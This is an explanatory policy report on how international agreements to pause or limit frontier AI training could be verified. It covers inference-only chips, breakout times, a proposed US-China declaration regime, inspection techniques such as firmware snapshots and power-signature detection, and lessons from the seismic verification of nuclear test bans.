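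Other inference chips are much less restrictive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably repurpose some of them for training with little effort, and cites a blog post by someone who did this with Amazon's Inferentia. It rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. Designers would have to make them especially bad at training, and governments would have to expect determined attempts to get around the restrictions. If a chip could still train at 1% of an ordinary chip's speed, a million of them would do the work of 10,000 ordinary chips.

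If the design works, though, it removes one of Krueger's main difficulties. He writes in Fortune that nobody could use these chips to advance the frontier even if they stole or smuggled them (Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*). A missing shipment would no longer threaten the agreement. Inspectors would have to check each chip's design, but they could do this before the chip left the factory and would not need to watch every computation. Checking designs is still harder than confirming that a factory has closed.

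### Who could stop production

Governments could halt production because so few companies can make the chips. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The machines' mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Koopmanschap and Barten identify two more bottlenecks, in memory and packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two, with no alternative of comparable scale.

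The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If larger chips of the same kind can also work without them, governments could cut off AI chipmakers' access to both and still allow production of inference-only chips. An inspector who found either in an AI chip would then have good evidence of a breach.

Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build secretly today. Openly defying the pause would be easier. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. Huawei already makes AI chips, so control over ASML would not be enough to stop Chinese production. The working paper therefore assumes that China agrees to the pause. If China did not agree, Fithian thinks other governments could slow it down a lot, but imposing a pause on a superpower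 would be much harder.

### What "a decade or more" depends on

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a violator needs fewer chips every year to repeat that run in the same time. The number needed falls to what a violator can hide after

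t = log(100,000 ÷ hidden chips) ÷ log(g) years

| Chips a violator can hide | Methods improve 3× a year | 2× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 10 years | 17 years |

At the threefold rate MIRI uses, none of these cases lasts ten years. For the pause to last that long when a violator can hide 10,000 chips, which is about the most that satellites might miss, methods could improve by no more than about 26% a year. The table may be too pessimistic, because it counts a repeat of Astra as the violation, whereas the pause aims to stop anyone going beyond it. A run ten times larger would add 2.1 years to each figure in the threefold column, but all three would still be below ten years.

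The claim of a decade therefore requires progress in methods to slow sharply, which a pause would probably cause. Researchers test new methods by training models, and most of them would lose the chips they need. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't prevent research in secret data centres. Researchers could also use approved models to look for better methods, as Krueger warned about fixed lists, though they would still need some training-capable chips to test those methods.

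A production halt would help most with a problem described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two rival countries that pause while their stock of computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other country has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9. A halt would stop the growth in computing power, but better training methods would still shorten the response time.

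### Breakout with and without the old chips

The usual alternative is to keep making training-capable chips and monitor them. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines such a plan, which resembles MIRI's draft treaty. People could still run existing models, but if a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, governments would have to monitor inference as well, even on small clusters.

A hardwired pause would at first be as easy to break out of as an ordinary pause, because the old chips would still exist. Fithian accepts that, until enough inference-only chips were available, governments would have to verify that nobody was training AI on the old ones. The proposal would therefore initially depend on the same monitoring tools as an ordinary pause, some of which he says are still in development.

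Fithian's figures put the Astra run at 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months. The times in the first three rows below are that range divided by the number of chips, which generously assumes that doubling the chips halves the time.

| What the violator has | Time to repeat the Astra run |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 monitored chips, which it seizes | 12 to 18 days |
| 100,000 monitored chips, which it seizes | 4 to 6 months |
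| 20,000 hidden chips | 20 to 30 months |
| No training-capable chips, but a suitable factory | Perhaps a year |
| No training-capable chips and no factory | Years |

The fourth row is a rough estimate. Older designs for chips that can train AI would still exist, but a violator would need several months to manufacture advanced chips and another four to six months for the training run. A hardwired pause would give less warning than Krueger's original plan because it keeps the factories open. But no single government controls every step of production, so a violator might have a factory and still lack memory chips or spare parts for the factory's machines.

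Hidden chips matter more once governments have retired the rest. Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. If so, they would miss about 20,000 of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. The third row shows how long those 20,000 would take. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for, 50 times as many. Those million chips probably have many owners, but a state that gathered a tenth of them could repeat the Astra run in months.

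Fithian is optimistic because companies report large equipment purchases to the tax authorities. A company that bought $10 million of computer equipment without reporting it would lose a large deduction. This argument is convincing for American companies, but less so for smuggled chips or for a government that wants to hide its own purchases. Cheating on the scale of the Astra run would still be hard to conceal. Fithian compares it to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection instead of one painting, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

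Old chips also wear out. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, puts their useful life at one to three years, partly because heavy use causes thermal and electrical stress. Hidden chips would wear out too, but a violator could make them last longer by leaving them switched off until needed.

On the same estimate, lawful businesses would run short of computing power if existing chips lasted three years and inference-only replacements took four to arrive. Governments could start producing the new chips before halting production of the old ones, but they would then have more old chips to retire later.

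### Costs, exemptions and the temptation to cheat

People would lose much less from a hardwired pause than from dismantling the industry, because they could keep using existing models. Fortune (2026) reports that demand for AI chips is already shifting from training to inference. People would still miss any benefits that better models would have brought. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

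They also suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Because this exemption depends on purpose, inspectors would again have to judge what a computation was for. The host country could also seize the site. Limiting each site's size would reduce both problems. The Astra run, for example, would take 40 to 60 months on 10,000 chips.

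The three authors think that a pause could hold despite the temptation to cheat because governments would be playing a repeated game. A government that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of cooperation later, and monitoring makes the others more likely to find out. This argument assumes that the others could still punish the cheater later. Krueger believes that AI could give one nation control over the future, and a government that expected to gain that control would not worry about retaliation. Other governments would have to stop it before it built such an AI, so the pause depends on breakout time even if both sides value cooperation.

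China may have less to gain from cheating than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. The article is about an American slowdown without a treaty, but a secret Chinese project during a pause would also have no new American models to learn from. In Gan's model, which includes this effect, a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests. A secret American project would not have this problem, so China would have more reason to worry about cheating than the United States would.

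The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which appeared before the working paper, rejects treaties of this kind because of the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American power, especially promises to defend allies, with preventing further spread. Eichengreen and his co-authors, by contrast, take the history of nuclear containment as a reason to try an agreement. The nuclear comparison probably understates how well controlling the chip supply could limit AI training, because 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, while a run like Astra's takes more than 100,000 chips. That advantage would shrink each year if training methods kept improving.

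Holliday told Nautilus that the hardest part might simply be political willingness, though he thought that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could change it quickly.

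## A proposed US-China duty to declare large training runs

Two governments might agree to tell each other before they train a large model, even if neither will stop making AI chips. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines such an agreement between the United States and China. He deliberately chose a demanding case, in which both countries would forbid any training run above a set amount of compute unless the developer declared it in advance and accepted monitoring.

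Training runs of any size would stay legal, so neither country would have to give up a capability. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. An undeclared run above the threshold would still clearly be a breach, whatever its purpose.

National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the two didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond, such as with closer inspection or the loss of market access.

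Daley thinks this bargain is plausible only if both sides expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency race to catch up would be worse than giving up secrecy. He assumes these conditions and doesn't claim to show that they hold. The country in the lead has less to gain from being warned, so the United States would probably be harder to persuade than China.

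### How better monitoring can increase distrust

To check whether a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley draws here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to prove compliance also exposes weaknesses.

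The problem is worse for some technologies than others. A missile silo has one use, and a satellite can see it. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the plant and may see trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A large data centre is about as visible as a silo, but its purpose is about as hard to judge from outside as a fermenter's.

Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Better analysis, including by AI, removes some of the doubt but also extracts more secrets from the same data, perhaps years after the inspectors collected it. The inspected government therefore assumes the worst about what its data will reveal and restricts access further. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to the remaining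 doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access. How much doubt is acceptable is a political decision, as it was in 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of yearly inspections for a nuclear test ban.

The argument is convincing about the direction of these effects but gives little indication of their size. These effects don't always prevent agreement, since Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties. Agreement depends largely on how many secrets each method exposes for the assurance it provides. Daley's main technical requirement, which he calls filterability, is that a method should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks,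 but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could be filterable against a hostile state.

### Two inspection tasks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of compute from searching for undeclared ones. Part of that search is for hidden data centres, and enforcing the draft treaty that bans large runs also requires finding them. At a known data centre, an inspector may have to show that no large training run is taking place, or that a permitted run is the one its developer declared.

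To show that a site is not hosting a large training run, an inspector mostly needs physical evidence, such as the number of chips, the links between them and the power they draw. The inspector can gather this without seeing the developer's code or data, but has to account for nearly all of the site's computing time, because a large run could fit into the unaccounted time.

To check a declared run, an inspector needs evidence about the model's parameters, training data and code, and some proof that these belong together. Laboratories guard this information most closely. Under a ban on large runs, inspectors would only have to detect them, because any large run would be a breach. Daley's agreement requires inspectors both to detect large runs and to check the declared ones, because a data centre with a permitted run also shows all the physical signs of training.

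If the agreement regulates only the size of runs, inspectors can rely partly on compute accounting: they confirm the declared uses of a site's chips and check that too little computing time remains for a violation. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed can perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run from the earlier examples took place there, about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP remains. That is too little for an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP but enough for one of 10^24.

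The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If the chips can run at 50% of full speed, the unexplained remainder is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times as much. Inspectors would also have to add up the remainders across months and sites. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better estimates of achievable efficiency.

They limit their methods to uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. For example, 3,000 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. Their methods therefore suit a threshold near Europe's 10^25 FLOP much better than one at the 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty.

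### Checking a declared run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes step by step how an inspector could check a run without seeing the developer's secrets. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

The scheme starts on the chips used for training, each of which holds part of the model's parameters in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the chip and send a copy of those parameters to the owner's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash, a short string that identifies the copied data. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

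The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (complete copies of the parameters saved at intervals). Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register of owners, check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to provide the transcript of the run that produced it.

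The inspectors then have to check whether the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they would choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they would repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint on the listed data and compare the result with the later one. Small variations in the hardware can make the results differ even when the transcript is true, so the inspectors would accept any difference below a set tolerance.

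This would happen on a trusted cluster, an isolated group of chips that both sides have vetted. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then supply the real data inside the cluster. Software there would check that the data matched the hashes, that the re-run segments gave matching results and that the run had followed the rules. The inspectors would see the results of these checks but never the data. In theory, this comes close to what Daley means by filterability.

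Most of the scheme is still a proposal. The re-running step comes from research on "proof of learning", which was meant to settle who owns a model. Other researchers have defeated the original version. A treaty needs a method that is harder to defeat, because a government might spend more on faking a transcript than the original run cost. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work.

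Nvidia set a precedent for the logging when it used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips. But the logging firmware would need a reliable way to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Until one exists, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

### How many checks are enough

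Suppose that a fraction f of the segments in a transcript is false, and inspectors re-run n segments chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 100 checks give

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

and 300 checks give 95%.

| Share of segments that is false | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
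| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the transcript has 10,000 equal segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the training. For the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run, that is 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about eight days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, so 3% seems tolerable.

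The formula assumes that the developer commits to the transcript before the inspectors choose segments, and that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs expose only half of the false segments, 300 checks catch a transcript in which 1% of segments are false 78% of the time instead of 95%. Honest segments can also fail. If hardware noise pushes one in a thousand over the tolerance, 300 checks produce at least one false alarm in 26% of honest runs. The inspectors could loosen the tolerance, but they would then miss more false segments. Engineers can measure how the tolerance affects both error rates, but the two governments would have to decide which error they consider worse.

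Random checks work well against a transcript that is largely false but often miss a few false details. Baker and colleagues accept a similar limit on their methods, which they expect can verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

The same formula shows how many chips to inspect. Suppose a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP lasts a year. It needs at least 314 H100s, even at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a random chip has a 0.31% chance of being one of them. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so there is a 95% chance that a chip in the run logged at least one in the past month. A random inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of about 0.3%, and 771 inspections a year find some with a probability of 90%. His results for other runs are:

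| Size of the run (FLOP) | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of inspections needed is almost inversely proportional to the size of the run. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor the whole world for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take about ten times as many inspectors as Shavit estimates for 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 would also take about ten times as many once chips were ten times faster, because fewer chips could do the same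 run.

With these figures, inspectors are guaranteed to detect only runs at least twice as large as the threshold, and detection may come as late as 30 days after a run ends. By then the model exists and its owner may have copied it. That would be too late for Daley's agreement, which is meant to give warning. Shavit proposes that inspectors sample continuously and react at a fraction of the real threshold, which again requires more inspections.

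### Showing that a site does no large training

Power measurements can show within minutes that training is going on. In each step of a large training run, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because user requests arrive and finish at different times. An inspector can clamp a meter around the site's supply cable and look for the cycle without accessing the chips or the code.

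In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a technique from sonar to develop a detector that follows the beat in power draw as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs a meter that takes only two readings a second.

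Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight concealment strategies, and only one defeated the detector. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the strategy also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are many checks or many sites. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at a single honest site. At a rate of 0.1% per site per day, 1,000 honest sites would produce about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. MIRI's draft treaty would allow only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

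If one more site were training in secret and had an 87% chance of detection each day, a single alarm would be about as likely to be false as true. Inspectors could rule out most random errors by waiting a day to see whether the alarm recurred. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method detects a regular schedule and not training itself, so legitimate work on a similar schedule would still cause false alarms.

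The tests of the detector used simulated power data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a study of Microsoft's cloud that measured systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. Those measurements support the idea of detecting training from its power use, but nobody seems to have tested the detector on the power supply of a real AI data centre.

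Other tests in 2026 took measurements closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe on a chip's power cables that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. They also cite a method that reads the chip's own activity counters once a second. This method was 98.2% accurate, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) describes a monitor that learns the normal electrical pattern of declared work and flags anything else. It flagged all openly run training in the data used to develop it. The result depends on clean reference measurements, so both governments would have to supervise the calibration.

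Progress has been fast. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study had measured false alarms for power-based detection and nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Researchers have now done some of both, but mostly on single chips or in simulation. Measurements at the chip are more accurate but require inspectors to get much closer to the hardware.

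Inspectors could also watch or limit the traffic between chips. Chips in a training run constantly exchange large updates to the model, while a chatbot only has to send and receive text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group would have fast internal links and very slow outside connections that could carry text but not training updates. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP on their own, but only about seven months to reach 10^24.

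Inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code, and would learn almost nothing about the work on the chips. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing equipment would be enough. But the limits would make a site useless for legal large runs, so Daley's agreement could apply them only at sites its parties had declared for inference.

A network tap, a device vetted by both sides, would give much more detail by intercepting the data passing between chips and comparing them with the declared work. The most ambitious versions sit beside the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can also save copies of its memory or restrict which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But in 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design of suitable taps and the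 software to interpret their data as open problems.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from its own successful attempts, makes both inspection tasks harder. In the training formula, generating an attempt (inference) takes 2N operations per token, and learning from it takes 6N. If the model generates ten attempts of equal length and learns from one, it uses 20N operations per token for inference and 6N for training. Inference is then about 77% of the computation, although all of the computation serves to improve the model.

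Inspectors can no longer rule out a large training run by checking what most of the chips are doing, because generating attempts for training looks much like serving customers. The agreement would have to specify whether generated attempts count towards the threshold. If they do, inspectors need to know where the generated text goes. That information is more sensitive than a power reading because it may include customers' conversations.

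Changes in the parameters would be better evidence of training. Reinforcement learning keeps changing them, whereas a site that only serves customers runs the same model until the company replaces it, so successive snapshots there should have matching hashes. Shavit suggested using snapshots to verify inference too, though not specifically for this purpose. Companies update their products often, so they would have to declare each new version, but they would only need to reveal a hash.

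Reinforcement learning also makes a declared run harder to check. Shavit suggests that developers log a hash of their data before training begins, so that they can't invent a false transcript to fit the snapshots later. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its data during the run, so developers can't commit to it in advance. Shavit saw no obvious solution in 2023. Inspectors would also have to repeat some of the generation, and the same model can give different outputs even on the same input. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this, but for a treaty, these methods would have to work on the software that laboratories use.

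### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The last three rely on people and need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

Inspectors could also start visiting declared data centres at once, to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But it does poorly by Daley's measure, because inspectors would see a great deal that has nothing to do with compliance.

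Some chips already have useful security features. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing keeps data hidden from the owner of the machine that processes it. Companies use both to protect against theft. These features would have to be stronger to support a treaty, because a government that holds a chip can attack it physically, and a rival government may suspect the chip's designer of helping it. Chinese inspectors, for example, would have to trust chips that American companies design. Open designs would make that easier, and by 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt a shared open-source security component.

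| Method | State of development | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts, cameras | Usable now | No large training |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now, effectiveness unknown | Both tasks |
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | In use, but not proven against a hostile state | Declared runs |
| Power meters on the site's supply | Meters exist, detection tested in simulation | No large training |
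| Sensors and activity counters at the chip | Research prototypes | No large training |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Proposal using existing technology | No large training |
| Network taps | Proposal | Both tasks |
| Partial re-running of training | Research methods, not yet secure | Declared runs |
| Snapshots in firmware, trusted clusters | Proposals | Declared runs |

Most methods for showing that no large training is happening are closer to being usable than those for checking a declared run, and they expose fewer secrets. For known sites, this favours a ban on large runs, or at least a rule that confines them to a few places. Under such a rule, inspectors could use the intrusive methods only at those places and rely on meters and slow links everywhere else.

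Using several methods for the same task helps if they fail independently. Three methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch

1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

A careful violator would cheat in the way inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors caught 99% of violations at known sites but 30% at hidden ones, the agreement would be only about 30% effective against such a violator.

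A party can also refuse to cooperate. Shavit would treat refusal as evidence of a breach, as would Baker and colleagues. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do the same. Inspectors then don't have to prove what happened at a site they couldn't enter. This works less well if the government can plausibly say it is protecting military secrets, as it often would be.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

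The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but their public statements concern accidents, testing and military use, not the declaration of training runs. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to incidents. In the official announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI.

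Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

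None of this commits either country to admitting inspectors. In a speech in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

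Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. Daley's proposed duty to declare training runs also depends on domestic reporting, an agreed threshold and a permanent office. But a government can check a declaration only with some access to the other country's data centres, whereas an incident often becomes visible by itself.

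Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is roughly the situation in which Daley expects the leader to see little benefit in warning.

China might be more willing to accept inspections if it got more access to American chips in return. Shavit suggests, as do Baker and colleagues, that Washington might relax its export controls if inspectors could verify how Chinese companies used the chips. American companies would then regain sales. Washington doesn't seem to be offering this, since Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

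The American laboratories' ideas are somewhat closer to a duty to declare. Dario Amodei's outline for American legislation, for example, includes risk assessments before training, and a company that had written one could declare the run with little extra work. A treaty would still have to settle how Chinese inspectors could check an American company's declaration without learning how to build the model.

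Governments and laboratories could test the methods before anyone negotiates a treaty. Daley notes that a group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI is moving too fast for a project that long, so he suggests short trials to find out what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Each country could start by running its own trials, sharing the results but keeping the sensitive details secret.

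## Nuclear test limits of 150 kilotons and zero

Countries have negotiated both a threshold and a ban for nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty that bans tests of any size. Other countries check both limits mainly with seismometers, so comparing the two shows how verification changes when a threshold becomes a ban.

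### From a failed ban to a threshold

Governments took up test limits after an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific in 1954 with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. American, Soviet and British negotiators began talks on a complete ban in 1958. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so checking compliance would have required on-site inspections. By early 1963, as Mark Daley recounts in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

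The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where inspectors would have been needed. Both countries went on testing underground, and the number of tests did not fall, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress.

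The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13, so the treaty still allowed tests more than 11 times as powerful. Both countries kept developing new warheads. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for single peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging a canal, so verifiers did not have to decide what an explosion was for.

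Because weapons designers could not predict yields exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental excesses a year would not count as violations. Applying even this numerical limit therefore required some judgment.

### Estimating yield from seismic waves

The first waves to arrive from a distant explosion are compressional waves, which travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure their amplitude and period, correct for distance, and average the results from many stations. This gives the body-wave magnitude, mb, which they relate to the yield Y, in kilotons, with the formula

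mb = a + b log Y

Here a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the rise in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both constants by fitting a line to explosions of known yield. In the 1980s the Americans knew the yields of their own tests and some French tests, but very few Soviet yields.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula for each country's main test site:

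Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose that the stations report a magnitude of 6.0. The Nevada constants give

log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57, so Y = 370 kilotons

and the Semipalatinsk constants give

log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07, so Y = 117 kilotons

The first result is about two and a half times the limit, and the second is a fifth below it. Any magnitude between 5.68 and 6.08 indicates a breach with one pair of constants and compliance with the other.

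The constants a and b differ between the two sites because the rock is different. Nevada is geologically young, and hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep below the surface absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. Hot rock absorbs high frequencies most, and small explosions emit a larger share of their energy at those frequencies, which helps to explain why b differs as well as a. For the same yield, the magnitudes at the two sites differ by about 0.5 units at 1 kiloton and 0.4 at 150 kilotons.

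There is still no agreed pair of constants. Under those in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), a magnitude of 6.0 corresponds to a yield of 300 kilotons at Nevada and 103 at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists were still revising the Semipalatinsk figures in 2020.

### The accusations of the 1980s

American officials estimated the yield of each Soviet test with a formula derived mostly from Nevada data, after subtracting a "bias correction" from the test's magnitude. Panels of seismologists repeatedly advised them to subtract more, and they raised the correction several times in a decade. With this formula, making the correction 0.1 smaller raises every estimate by about a third, for example from 150 kilotons to 200.

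In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Two arguments supported the accusation. Several tests at Semipalatinsk had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the largest Soviet tests there had grown about two years after the treaty was signed.

The Office of Technology Assessment found neither argument convincing. It printed estimates by Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues for the six largest Semipalatinsk explosions between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, these ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface-wave data, where available, lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. A sceptic might discount Sykes's estimates because he favoured a complete ban and sat on the study's advisory panel. But Lawrence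 Livermore, a weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to play down Soviet cheating, also concluded that the pattern of tests was consistent with the limit.

The growth in yields resembled an increase at Semipalatinsk before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may simply have moved its large tests there from an Arctic site.

Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. Roughly as many American tests did when seismologists analysed them the same way. Random error would produce this result, because if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will come out higher.

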